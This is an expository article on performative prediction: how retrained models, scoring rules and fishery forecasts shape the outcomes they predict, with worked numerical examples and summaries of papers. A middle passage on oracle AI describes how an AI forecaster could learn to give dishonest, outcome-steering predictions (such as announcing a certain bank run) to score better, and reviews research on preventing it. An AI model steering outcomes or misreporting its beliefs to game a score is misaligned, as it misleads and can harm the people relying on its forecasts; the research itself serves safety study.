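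A penalty can do harm in this situation. With g = −1.5, the stable factor is −2, so a forecast opposite in sign to the signal comes true. A penalty of 1 makes retraining converge, but to a factor of +2. The forecast is then 2H while the outcome is 4H, and the excess deployment risk is 4. Keeping the original model would have given 2.25, and ignoring the signal would have given 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the equilibria that mattered.

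They also examine whether a cleverer procedure could always find a stable model when plain retraining fails. With one coefficient, simple algebra gives the answer, but with many coefficients that affect one another, finding it can be extremely hard. Once the ratio exceeds 1 by a margin comparable to the precision the analyst wants, the task becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and people respond linearly. In the worst case, the number of refits that any refitting method needs grows exponentially.

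*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by having the analyst choose at random among the models deployed so far. The models must come from a *no-regret* procedure, one whose average loss over time is hardly higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. The random mixture is then approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture produced. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond, so it covers schools and hospitals that act when a forecast crosses a threshold.

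If an outcome is 0 when the forecast is above ½ and 1 otherwise, no forecast is stable, and refitting on the latest outcome gives forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1. Refitting on all past outcomes, starting from a forecast of 1, gives 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, and the forecasts approach ½. About half of the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, so no fixed forecast would have fitted them better.

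### Stable and still bad

A stable model is not always worth reaching. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore close to the best one when feedback (ε) is weak compared with the curvature of the loss (γ). But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest deployment risk of any model.

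An invented case with the same structure shows how an analyst can end up there. A streaming service chooses how prominently to show a new genre, on a scale θ from 0 to 1. Showing it costs θ²/2 and earns θ times the genre's popularity, which rises with exposure and equals 0.75θ. At full exposure, profit is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An analyst who treats the observed popularity of 0.75 as fixed would reduce exposure to 0.75. Popularity then drops to 0.56, the analyst reduces exposure again, and the genre eventually disappears. Profit is then zero, the lowest possible, but the analyst sees no reason in the data to change the exposure.

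The ratio εβ/γ is 0.75 here, so the retraining theorem applies and its guarantee holds. The upper bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models is 1.5, which is uninformative because the scale runs only from 0 to 1. A ridge penalty would speed up the decline.

### When the analyst sees only some of the outcomes

All of these results assume that the analyst can observe everyone's outcome. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns a definitive diagnosis only for the patients it tests. Statisticians call such outcomes *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on the accepted cases alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that full data would give, even without feedback.

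In their example there are two groups, one with 90% of the applicants and one with 10%, and everybody would repay. The model cannot represent this because it has a single coefficient, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's score by the same amount. With full data, the best coefficient is zero. But if the bank starts with any positive coefficient, it lends only to the small group and sees only that group's repayments. Retraining on this data raises the coefficient to the highest value allowed, which gives the other 90% the highest predicted probability of default that the model permits.

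Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the features of rejected applicants, which the bank has, together with a range for each one's probability of repaying. The analyst uses the real outcome for accepted applicants and an upper limit on the loss over that range for rejected ones. In a logistic model, a single refit of this kind differs from the full-data refit by at most R/γ times the average width of the ranges, where R is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector and accepted applicants count as having zero width. If the bank rejects 40% of applicants and each one's range is 0.2 wide, the limit is 0.08R/γ. Repeated refits may not converge, but they stay within a bounded distance of the stable model. In the lending simulation, the procedure performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible.

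A range from 0 to 1 is always correct but gives a weak limit. The bank can narrow the ranges with records of people it accepted in the past, if repayment behaviour doesn't change too much between models. Stronger curvature also tightens the limit, which is another benefit of a ridge penalty, but it doesn't make the full-data model better.

### The penalty that restores the original relationship

Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, worked out how large a ridge penalty should be when an analyst retrains a linear regression. They retrain the model until it settles and then measure its error on the untouched population, which is a different target from the one in Schmitt's trading theorem.

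In their model, giving a feature the coefficient θ changes its real effect on the outcome by bθ. This is a *label shift*, meaning that only outcomes change and the feature stays the same. A positive b makes the forecast self-fulfilling. With one feature, the model is the trading model with b = −g.

Suppose that buyers originally pay 10 (in thousands) for a garden, and that they pay more once a popular valuation model puts a price on it, with b = 0.2. The analyst deploys a value of 10, and the market moves to 12. The next refit gives 12, which moves the market to 12.4, and so on until both reach 12.5. In general, for uncorrelated features with a variance of 1 and the same b, a model with a true coefficient of θ* settles at

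θ*/(1 + λ − b).

Setting λ = b cancels the feedback and restores θ*. With λ = 0.2, the refit after the first deployment is 12/1.2 = 10. If feedback is self-negating, with b = −0.2, the unpenalised model settles at 8.33, which is too low. The penalty that restores 10 is −0.2, which rewards large coefficients instead of penalising them.

When features are correlated, the settled coefficients are (I + λΣ⁻¹ − D)⁻¹θ*, where I is the identity matrix, Σ contains the features' variances and covariances, and D contains the feedback. For weak feedback, Cyffers and colleagues find that the best penalty is proportional to b̄, the average feedback on the features that affect the outcome. They also include *spurious* features, which have no effect of their own but are correlated with features that do. If each feature that affects the outcome has one spurious partner with a correlation of 0.4, the best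 penalty under their formula is 16% lower.

A single penalty treats all features alike, so it can't cancel feedback that differs between them. If two uncorrelated features have equal true coefficients and feedback of 0.3 and 0.1, a model without a penalty overstates the coefficients by 43% and 11%. With λ = 0.2, it overstates the first by 11% and understates the second by 9%. The remaining error is roughly the variance of the feedback across features. If the feedback were 0.2 and −0.2, the average would be zero and the formula would set the penalty to zero, although the model would overstate one coefficient by 25% and understate the other by 17%.

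### Few samples and a lot of noise

These results assume that the analyst has enough data to measure every coefficient exactly. Cyffers and colleagues also examine models with more features than samples. In those models, a penalty is useful even without feedback because it keeps the model from fitting noise. Feedback makes the best penalty larger or smaller, depending on the noise.

Self-fulfilling feedback raises the best penalty when there is little noise, as before, but lowers it when there is a lot. When features greatly outnumber samples, the effect reverses at a noise variance of about half the signal variance. In simulations with a signal variance of 1 and 4,000 samples, feedback of 0.2 raised the best penalty when the noise variance was 0.04 and lowered it when the noise variance was 0.49.

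Cyffers and colleagues explain informally that noise makes the model less confident, so it returns towards its prior and the feedback matters less. Another explanation is that a penalty large enough to control heavy noise leaves the coefficients too small, and self-fulfilling feedback undoes some of this shrinking by strengthening the signal in the next round's data. This also fits their finding that, with the best penalty and scarce samples, self-fulfilling feedback lowers the error on the untouched population whatever the noise level, while self-negating feedback raises it. The mathematics covers only weak feedback, since it drops all terms in the square of the feedback.

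Three experiments used real records. In the first, the model predicted house prices from eight features, with feedback on three of them: local income, bedrooms and occupancy. The second used data from the Law School Admission Council, and the model predicted students' grades from 22 features, with feedback on about half of them. In both, Cyffers and colleagues varied the average feedback from 0 to 0.2 and retrained the model four times.

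| Data | Samples per round | Best penalty as self-fulfilling feedback grows | Error at the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4,000 | rises | rises |
| Law school | 4,000 | rises | rises |
| Law school | 100 | falls | falls |

The last row follows the pattern for few samples and high noise, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because there are still more samples (100) than features (22). Other ways of restraining a model gave broadly similar results. One exception was the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients. Its best setting hardly changed with feedback in the small samples.

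The third experiment trained a neural network to predict credit default. Applicants whom the previous model would have refused copied features from another person's record with a probability that the researchers varied. Accuracy dropped sharply as copying became more common. A ridge penalty prevented part of the drop, and the best penalty grew with the amount of copying. This is the same direction as in the formula λ = b, although the formula does not cover this case because the feedback changes people's features and not their outcomes.

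All three experiments used real records but simulated the feedback. Cyffers and colleagues say that no available dataset contains a real performative shift, so they altered the outcomes or features by a rule. The experiments show that the theory still works with correlated features and relationships that aren't quite linear. They can't show whether house buyers or students respond this way, or how strongly, so an analyst who wants to set λ = b still has to find b.

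### Which way to shrink

In the earlier examples, shrinking was appropriate when outcomes move against the forecast, whereas Cyffers and colleagues recommend it when outcomes move with the forecast. Both are right because they have different targets and apply the penalty to different models.

A model that an analyst fits once, on data from before deployment, has a factor of 1/(1 + λ). A model that the analyst retrains until it settles has a factor of 1/(1 + λ + g). The target is 1 for the untouched population and 1/(1 + g) for deployment risk. Solving for λ in each case gives the penalty:

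| Target | Fitted once on past data | Retrained until it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error on the untouched population | 0 | −g |
| Lowest deployment risk | g | 0 |

The earlier advice, entry g, corrects a model that has not yet taken feedback into account, while the result of Cyffers and colleagues, entry −g, removes feedback that retraining has built into the model. An analyst who shrinks a retrained model because its forecasts are self-negating is correcting for the same feedback twice.

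The zero in the bottom right corner depends on having plenty of data and noise that the forecast doesn't affect. Cyffers and colleagues find that with at least twice as many features as samples, the penalty that minimises error on the shifted data grows with self-fulfilling feedback, at every noise level. With yes-or-no outcomes, the forecast also changes how predictable individual cases are. On the hospital ward, where g is 0.5, a model retrained with penalty λ settles at a forecast of 0.5 + 0.2/(1.5 + λ) for the frail group. With no penalty, this is the stable forecast of 0.633. A penalty of +0.5 lowers it to 0.60, which has the lowest deployment risk. Recovering the frail patients' return rate without visits, 0.70, requires a penalty of −0.5.

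Cyffers and colleagues prefer to test a model on the untouched population because the model can't score better there by steering people into a state that is easier to predict, and because the test shows whether retraining has amplified a bias. They concede that this choice could also mean ignoring real changes in society. On the ward, the untouched population is the right standard for forecasts the nurses use, but not for forecasts used to plan beds.

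A negative penalty can also prevent retraining from converging, because it reduces the curvature that convergence depends on. When λ = −g, the multiplier g/(1 + λ) becomes g/(1 − g), which is below 1 only if g is below 0.5. The ward is exactly at that limit, so if chance pushed one refit from 0.70 to 0.72, the next would give 0.68, then 0.72 again, and the error would never shrink. Where feedback is strongly self-negating, the analyst would do better to estimate directly what happens to patients whom nobody visits.

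## A yes-or-no forecast that pulls the outcome towards itself

If a public forecast leads people to expect high inflation, they may buy goods early and so drive prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives this example for the *drift model*, which describes self-fulfilling forecasts of yes-or-no events. An event, such as inflation above 3% next year, has probability p if nobody forecasts it. Publishing a forecast q moves the probability to

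r = αq + (1 − α)p,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. (In the trading example, α stood for adoption.)

A forecaster who has learned p from past data and publishes it will also be right in use, because q = p gives r = p. Even so, a different forecast usually has a lower deployment risk.

### The forecast with the lowest error

The expected squared error is r(1 − r) + (r − q)², as on the hospital ward. This simplifies to r − 2rq + q², and substituting the formula for r gives

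(1 − α)p + [α − 2(1 − α)p]q + (1 − 2α)q².

If α is below one half, this is a bowl-shaped curve in q. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point,

q = (2(1 − α)p − α)/(2(1 − 2α)),

and where the formula goes below 0 or above 1, the best forecast is 0 or 1. An equivalent form shows what the formula does:

q − ½ = (p − ½)(1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

The multiplier (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) is above 1 for every positive α below one half, so the best forecast exaggerates how far the event's probability is from one half. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the multiplier is 3 and the best forecast is 0.8.

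| Forecast q | Historical risk | Probability after publication | Outcome variance r(1 − r) | Squared miss (r − q)² | Deployment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.56 | 0.246 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.76 | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.240 |

The forecaster who says 0.8 is less accurate than the honest one on past data and more accurate in use, but makes the bolder forecast. The lower error in use comes entirely from steering the outcome, because the forecast makes the event more predictable even though it is 12 percentage points too high.

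When α is above one half, the error curve bends downwards, so the forecast with the lowest error is always an extreme one, 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. At α = 0.6, announcing the same event as certain raises its probability to 0.84 and cuts the error to 0.16. Even when p is one half, it is better to announce the event as certain or impossible, since either forecast has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of one half.

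### Why fixed noise removes the incentive

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into the same two parts as the table. For a yes-or-no event with probability r, the outcome variance r(1 − r) is largest when r is one half, so a forecaster can reduce it by pushing r towards 0 or 1.

Now suppose that the forecaster predicts a quantity, such as next month's average rent, and that publication shifts its mean in the same way but leaves the variance of the noise at σ². The expected squared error is then

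(1 − α)²(q − p)² + σ²,

where p is the mean without a forecast. Its lowest point is q = p for every α below 1, because shifting the mean doesn't make the outcome any easier to predict. The trading model also had fixed noise, which is why its stable forecast was optimal. But a forecast of a quantity can still bring the incentive back if it changes the noise, for example if a confident price forecast calms a market.

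### What proper scoring rules reward

Squared error is one of many *strictly proper scoring rules*. Such a rule scores a forecast against the outcome, and forecasters who cannot influence the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Another is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

Chan proves that in the drift model, no strictly proper rule makes p the best report unless p is exactly one half. In the table's example, raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the outcome variance by about 0.0008 and adds less than 0.00004 to the penalty for the miss. For small exaggerations, the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration while the reduction in variance grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always improves the expected score.

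Fines for misreporting that also grow with the square of the gap between the forecast and p can make the exaggeration small, but they don't remove it. With an expected fine of 1.8(q − p)², the best forecast in the example drops from 0.80 to 0.62. Chan therefore suggests paying the forecaster a fixed fee regardless of the outcome, so that only the fine depends on the report. This makes p the best report, but auditors have to be able to tell how far a forecast was from p. Chan concedes that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one, and that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

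The direction of the misreport depends on how people respond. In Chan's second model, forecasts near 0 or 1 push the event's probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The best-scoring forecasts in that model are too cautious.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, let the outcome's probability depend on the forecast in any way. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published. If the probability responds smoothly to the forecast, and that response is drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

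In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula for how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each equal the resulting probability of a run. But a forecast of 100% has a lower expected squared error than any of these. It raises the probability of a run to 94.6%, which gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the forecasts of 10% and 90%.

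Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, under squared error with two outcomes, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most the steepness of the response times the report's distance from one half. In the drift example this limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the difference in the table. The largest difference at α = 0.4 is 20 percentage points, which occurs when an event with a probability of two thirds before the forecast gets a forecast of 100% and then happens 80% of the time.

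For events with only two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the forecaster's best report as close to honesty as the designer likes, if the designer knows how steeply the outcome's probability can respond to the forecast. But the penalty for the same error then varies greatly with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecaster who would lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can have this guarantee.

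They are concerned with *oracle AI*, a proposed type of AI system that only makes predictions and doesn't pursue goals of its own. Developers already train language models with the log score. Training on past records does not directly reward steering, because a prediction cannot change what has already happened. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways a system could still end up steering outcomes. It might plan its predictions to get a high score, or competition might favour the models that score best in use. Selection by competition doesn't require AI or any intention to manipulate. If a newspaper kept whichever of two columnists had the lower error in use, over enough forecasts it would keep the one who says 0.8.

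### What happens to the event

Tsoy and colleagues compare a forecaster who minimises deployment risk with a naive one who ignores feedback and predicts from the available data. Their model allows feedback in either direction, and α is negative when forecasts are self-negating. For an event with an initial probability of 60%, their formulas give the following results.

| Feedback | Forecaster | Forecast | Probability after publication | Deployment risk |
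|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | Naive | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| α = 0.4 | Minimises deployment risk | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| α = −0.4 | Naive | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.256 |
| α = −0.4 | Minimises deployment risk | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.248 |

Minimising deployment risk improves accuracy by the same amount whether the forecast is self-negating or self-fulfilling. With a self-negating forecast, it also leaves the event's probability closer to the original 60%, and the better forecast is the cautious one, but with a self-fulfilling forecast it pushes the probability further from 60%.

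Steering can build up over time. Tsoy and colleagues also study events whose probability carries over partly from one period to the next, so each forecast affects the starting point for later ones. Suppose α is 0.2 and, without a forecast, half of the probability's deviation from 60% would carry over to the next period. A forecaster who starts from equilibrium and looks only one period ahead would forecast 63% and move the probability to 61%. A forecaster who minimises error over many periods, giving each period 90% of the weight of the one before, ends up forecasting 69%, and the probability settles at 63%.

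In one of their examples, a company estimates how often its drug works. A high estimate strengthens the placebo effect, so the drug helps more patients. But exaggerated estimates can make it harder to find the best drug. At α = 0.4, a drug that would cure 70% of patients and one that would cure 90% would both get a forecast of 100%.

These results assume a linear response of known strength and come only from theory and simulation. Tsoy and colleagues also find that with few observations, the naive forecast sometimes has the lower expected loss, because the correction for feedback also multiplies sampling errors.

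### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts can have the highest deployment risk uses an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the probability it produces, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average and passes demanding tests of calibration. These forecasts barely vary and the event happens about half the time, so they explain none of the variance in outcomes. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of 0.01.

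Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer, while Chan and Oesterheld et al. both treat steering for a better score as manipulation. Perdomo's example supports the claim that calibration is too weak a standard, but does not show that low error is the right one. Squared error gives the forecasts of 0 and 1 the same score, whether the event is a cure or a bank run. A forecaster who steers should therefore have a reason other than accuracy to prefer one outcome.

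### Forecasts for each possible action

One remedy is to forecast what would happen under each action people might take in response. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As with the nurses who visited only patients above a set forecast, no single forecast can be correct. The forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 70%, but the unit then withholds extra care and the patient's risk stays at 90%. A forecast that gives both risks is correct whatever the unit does.

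*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) sets out when this is possible. Typically, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome must not share a hidden cause. If a grim forecast also makes staff less attentive, the correct pair may again depend on the forecast. Similarly, conditioning on whether a patient takes a drug does not remove a placebo effect, because that effect works through what the patient believes.

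A forecaster can have a reason to lie even when giving a pair of forecasts that could both come true. In the intensive care unit, 90% of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it. Deaths are more predictable at the higher rate, so correct forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09 without extra care and 0.16 with it. A forecaster who wants the lower error can claim that 95% of patients die with extra care. The unit then withholds it, 90% die, and nobody tests the false claim. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of problem in general.

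They offer two ways round it. In the first, the unit could pay the forecaster according to how well patients do, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse action attractive. The unit would need to put a value on outcomes and know roughly how much better the best action is.

Alternatively, it could subtract an estimate of the outcome variance from the squared error, so that only the miss counts. This also works in the drift model, where a forecast of 0.8 would have an expected penalty of 0.0144 and a forecast of 0.6 would have none. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecasting policy, so this method can't be used for a single event such as next year's inflation. In the intensive care unit, the subtraction removes the reward for lying but adds no penalty, because the claim about extra care still goes untested.

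### Competing forecasters

Hudson has two or more forecasters compete, and rewards each one with their own score minus the average score of the others. Making the event more predictable then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody's reward increases.

Suppose both forecasters in the intensive care unit say that 95% of patients die with extra care. For each action, the unit believes the more favourable forecast, so if one forecaster switches to the true 20%, the unit provides the care. The honest forecaster's expected error is then 0.16 and the rival's is 0.72, so it is not an equilibrium for both to lie. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the unit chooses the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this whatever the decision-maker prefers.

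Hudson's theorems concern forecasts for each action, but the same scoring also works in the drift model. Suppose the average of two forecasts is published, and one forecaster honestly reports 0.6. If the other exaggerates and reports 0.8, the published forecast is 0.7 and the event's probability becomes 0.64. The exaggerator's expected error is 0.256 and the honest forecaster's is 0.232. The outcome's lower variance reduces both errors equally, but the exaggerator's report is further from 0.64. Reporting p is the best reply to an honest rival for every α below 1.

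The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. The decision-maker must also follow a suitable rule when forecasts conflict, which may mean ignoring some of them. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Forecasts for actions not taken can still be wrong, unless the decision-maker sometimes takes those actions at random.

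Hudson tested the method on neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded the networks for influencing the choice. Without competition, the networks became accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Competition between two predictions from the same network prevented this. It also reduced manipulation a network had already learned faster than training that removed the reward for influence. The two predictions differed slightly, which suggests the method tolerates small differences in information, but it has not been tested on forecasters who know very different things.

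### Shrinkage

Shrinking the forecast doesn't help in the drift example. A forecast of 0.55 has a deployment risk of 0.2445, compared with 0.240 for the honest forecast, and it lowers the event's probability from 60% to 58%. Only the honest forecast leaves that probability unchanged.

When events are rare, a cautious baseline can itself be close to an extreme. Suppose an event has a probability of 10% in one group and 5% in the whole population, and α is 0.2. Shrinking the group's forecast to 5% lowers the event's probability to 9% and the expected error from 0.090 to 0.0835. The forecast is too low, but it scores better because it makes the event rarer, so a conservative forecaster can also steer the outcome.

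A penalty on bold reports works better, at least on paper. Adding α(q − ½)² to the squared error makes p the best report in the drift model. This follows from Chan's equations, although Chan does not state it. The penalty's coefficient has to match α. If the forecast had no influence and the penalty were still 0.4(q − ½)², the best report for an event with a probability of 60% would be 57%. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because honest reports no longer score best when there is no feedback.

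Chan's model also allows a form of shrinkage that does not require knowing α. Suppose the publisher scores the forecaster's private report x by squared error, but publishes a forecast only half as far from one half, ½ + (x − ½)/2. The report with the lowest error is then

x = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − α)/(1 − α) = p.

Publishing a weaker forecast pulls the event's probability towards 0.5, which alone would lead the forecaster to report a probability too close to 0.5. But the forecaster still influences the event, which is a reason to report a probability too far from 0.5. The two effects cancel when the published forecast is exactly halfway between the report and 0.5. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the forecaster then reports 0.60, the public sees 0.55, and the event's probability becomes 0.58.

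This new derivation depends on a linear pull, squared error, and readers taking the published figure at face value. If readers learned of the rule and worked out the private report, they would respond to that instead, and the forecaster would again do best by reporting 0.8.

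## Fish population forecasts that set catch limits

A model forecasts how much a fish stock will grow, and a fishery manager uses the forecast to set the year's catch. The catch determines how many fish remain to breed, so the forecast affects the results of the next survey, which the manager uses to check the model.

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses simulated fisheries to show that a model with more accurate forecasts can lead to both fewer fish in the sea and smaller catches. Unlike the unshrunk forecaster in the trading example, the more accurate models here remain more accurate in use, but they lead to worse decisions.

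### Bass, herring and cormorants

One simulated manager looks after striped bass and cormorants, both of which eat river herring. The manager wants plenty of cormorants and large catches of bass and herring, and gives the birds half the weight. The herring are really three competing species, and nobody counts them. The manager has to choose one fixed level of fishing effort for bass and another for herring.

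Model A treats the three herring species as one but otherwise gets the food web right. Model B also treats them as one, leaves out the link between bass and herring, and oversimplifies the link between cormorants and herring. Both are consistent with the limited historical data.

Model A accurately forecasts a steady decline in bass and cormorants. The fishing effort that looks best under Model A causes this decline and yields only 38% of the maximum possible value. Model B forecasts too many bass and too few cormorants, but the effort that looks best under it yields almost that maximum.

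### One stock and two models

Boettiger's second example, with a single species, makes it easier to see how this happens. Let Y be the stock left after fishing, in arbitrary units. Both candidate models forecast that, apart from random variation, the stock will grow by

rY(1 − Y/K)

before the next season. Here r is the growth rate of a very small stock, and K is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing. An earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), sets r = 2 and K = 16 in Model 1, and r = 0.5 and K = 10 in Model 2. The simulated stock actually grows by 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10), which neither model can reproduce.

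Boettiger scored each forecast with the formula −(μ − x)²/σ² − log σ, where μ is the forecast stock size, σ is the forecast's stated spread, and x is the simulated stock size. A forecast scores badly if it misses by a lot relative to its spread, or if the spread is wide. Over 100 simulations of 100 steps each, Model 2 scored clearly better than Model 1, both without fishing and when catches were based on each model's own forecasts.

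Boettiger turned each model into a harvest rule with stochastic dynamic programming, an algorithm that considers every possible sequence of catches and finds the rule with the highest expected total value. Catches lose 1% of their value for each year of delay. Reed proved in 1979 that the best rule for stocks like these is essentially to leave the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch everything above that.

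The following growth figures come from the draft's formulas.

| Stock left after fishing | Growth under Model 1 | Growth under Model 2 | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.88 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1's forecasts are far too high at all three sizes, but it correctly predicts that the stock grows fastest at 8 units. Model 2's forecasts are much closer, but it puts the peak at 5. If we ignore the slight effect of discounting, a manager using Model 1 leaves 8 units in the water and catches 1.64 a year, while a manager using Model 2 leaves 5 and catches 0.63, less than two fifths as much. In Boettiger's simulations, which include random variation, managing with Model 1 also produced a much larger stock and a much higher economic return.

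Learning from new data made the results worse. Boettiger simulated a manager who began 99% confident in Model 1 and updated that confidence after each season. After one update, the manager was almost certain of Model 2. The fishery was worth 58% less than if the manager had used Model 1 throughout (69% less in the draft). With 42 candidate models instead of two, the loss was 32%.

These comparisons favour the manager who doesn't learn, because that manager happens to start with a model that leads to the right decision. A manager who started 99% confident in Model 2 would have lost little by learning. The simulations show that more data can make decisions worse, but Boettiger acknowledges that such examples can't establish how often this happens in real fisheries.

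### Why the data keep confirming the model

A manager who follows Model 2 leaves about 5 units in the water every year, so the surveys provide almost no information about how a stock of 8 would grow.

With the draft's numbers, the stock sizes and catches under Model 2 match its forecasts only loosely, though Boettiger describes them as consistently matching. Model 2 forecasts that a stock of 5 will grow to 6.25, but on average it grows to 5.63. If the random variation affects the whole stock, about 80% of the observations fall within the forecast's 95% range, but nearly all of them are below its centre. The average catch is half what the manager expected.

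Refitting the model removes this warning sign. If the manager keeps K at 10 and re-estimates r from the new data, r drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The model then forecasts growth of 0.63 from a stock of 5, which is correct on average. But growth in this kind of model peaks at half of K whatever the value of r, so the manager still leaves 5 units in the water. The refitted model is therefore performatively stable. The manager attributes the low growth to an unproductive stock, although overfishing is causing it.

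A model with K = 16 and r = 0.18 would forecast the same growth from a stock of 5, but it would put the best stock to leave at 8. Data from a stock that stays near 5 can hardly distinguish the two models, even though following the second would raise the catch by 160%.

### Cautious forecasts and cautious catches

For a stock of 8, Model 1 forecast nearly five times the actual growth, so it was not a conservative predictor. A manager who used it still followed the more cautious policy, leaving more fish in the water. The example shows that accuracy can mislead, but it does not show that cautious forecasts are the remedy.

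Shrinking Model 2's growth forecasts would not help. Halving them at every size has the same effect as halving r, and leaves the recommended stock at 5. Lowering the model's estimate of K from 10 to 8 would make things worse, because the manager would then leave only 4 units in the water and the catch would drop to 0.31. The bass and cormorant case doesn't favour cautious forecasts either, because the better model's forecasts were too high for one species and too low for the other.

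Catching less than the model recommends helps in the single-species example. If a manager using Model 2 takes only 80% of the recommended catch each year, the stock left after fishing settles at an average of 5.17 instead of 5, and the average catch increases by 11% because a larger stock grows faster. The same cut would reduce the catch if the stock were already at its most productive size.

### Keeping a broader set of models

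Boettiger's main remedy is to consider a broader range of models instead of narrowing the choice to the best forecaster. Managers would use the models to express what they don't know and to test policies. Having many models is not enough. The 42 candidates in the simulation all had growth curves of the same form, so none could reproduce the actual curve. Boettiger notes that a more flexible statistical model could represent the simulated stock and, with enough data, avoid the trap, but expects no set of models to include the truth about a real ecosystem.

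A manager can also try a policy that none of the models recommends. If the manager lowered the quota until the stock reached 8, the refitted Model 2 would forecast growth of 0.40, but the stock would grow by 1.64. This would reveal the error, but fishers would catch less while the stock recovered. Boettiger warns that such experiments are not always a good idea.

Managers could also look for a policy that performs acceptably under many models, even if it isn't the best under any of them. Or they could do without a forecast, raising the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it slightly when it has not. This rule is not optimal, but it works for many stocks whose growth has a single peak.

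These examples assume that the manager can count the fish accurately. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, examined what happens when surveys are imprecise. Reed had proved that random variation in growth alone doesn't call for extra caution. Later economists allowed for some measurement error and concluded that greater uncertainty should lead to larger quotas. Memarzadeh and Boettiger attribute this odd result to shortcuts in the calculation, such as assuming that the manager learns the exact stock size after each season's fishing.

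Researchers used simulations and historical catch data to compare several rules for setting quotas. One rule, modeled on a common precaution, set the quota at 80% of the catch implied by *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. With moderate measurement error, stocks still collapsed under this rule, because it takes a fixed share of the estimated stock and so allows fishing to continue when few fish are left. A method that tracked how likely each stock size was, and planned future catches accordingly, avoided this overfishing and produced more economic value.

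### The American buffer against overfishing

Fishery managers in American federal waters usually set catch limits below the estimated overfishing threshold, by a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. The main fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, requires annual catch limits, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) issued guidance on them in *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines* (2009). Scientists first estimate a stock's *overfishing limit*, the catch above which overfishing occurs. The *acceptable biological catch* is usually lower, to allow for errors in that estimate, and the annual catch limit cannot exceed the acceptable biological catch.

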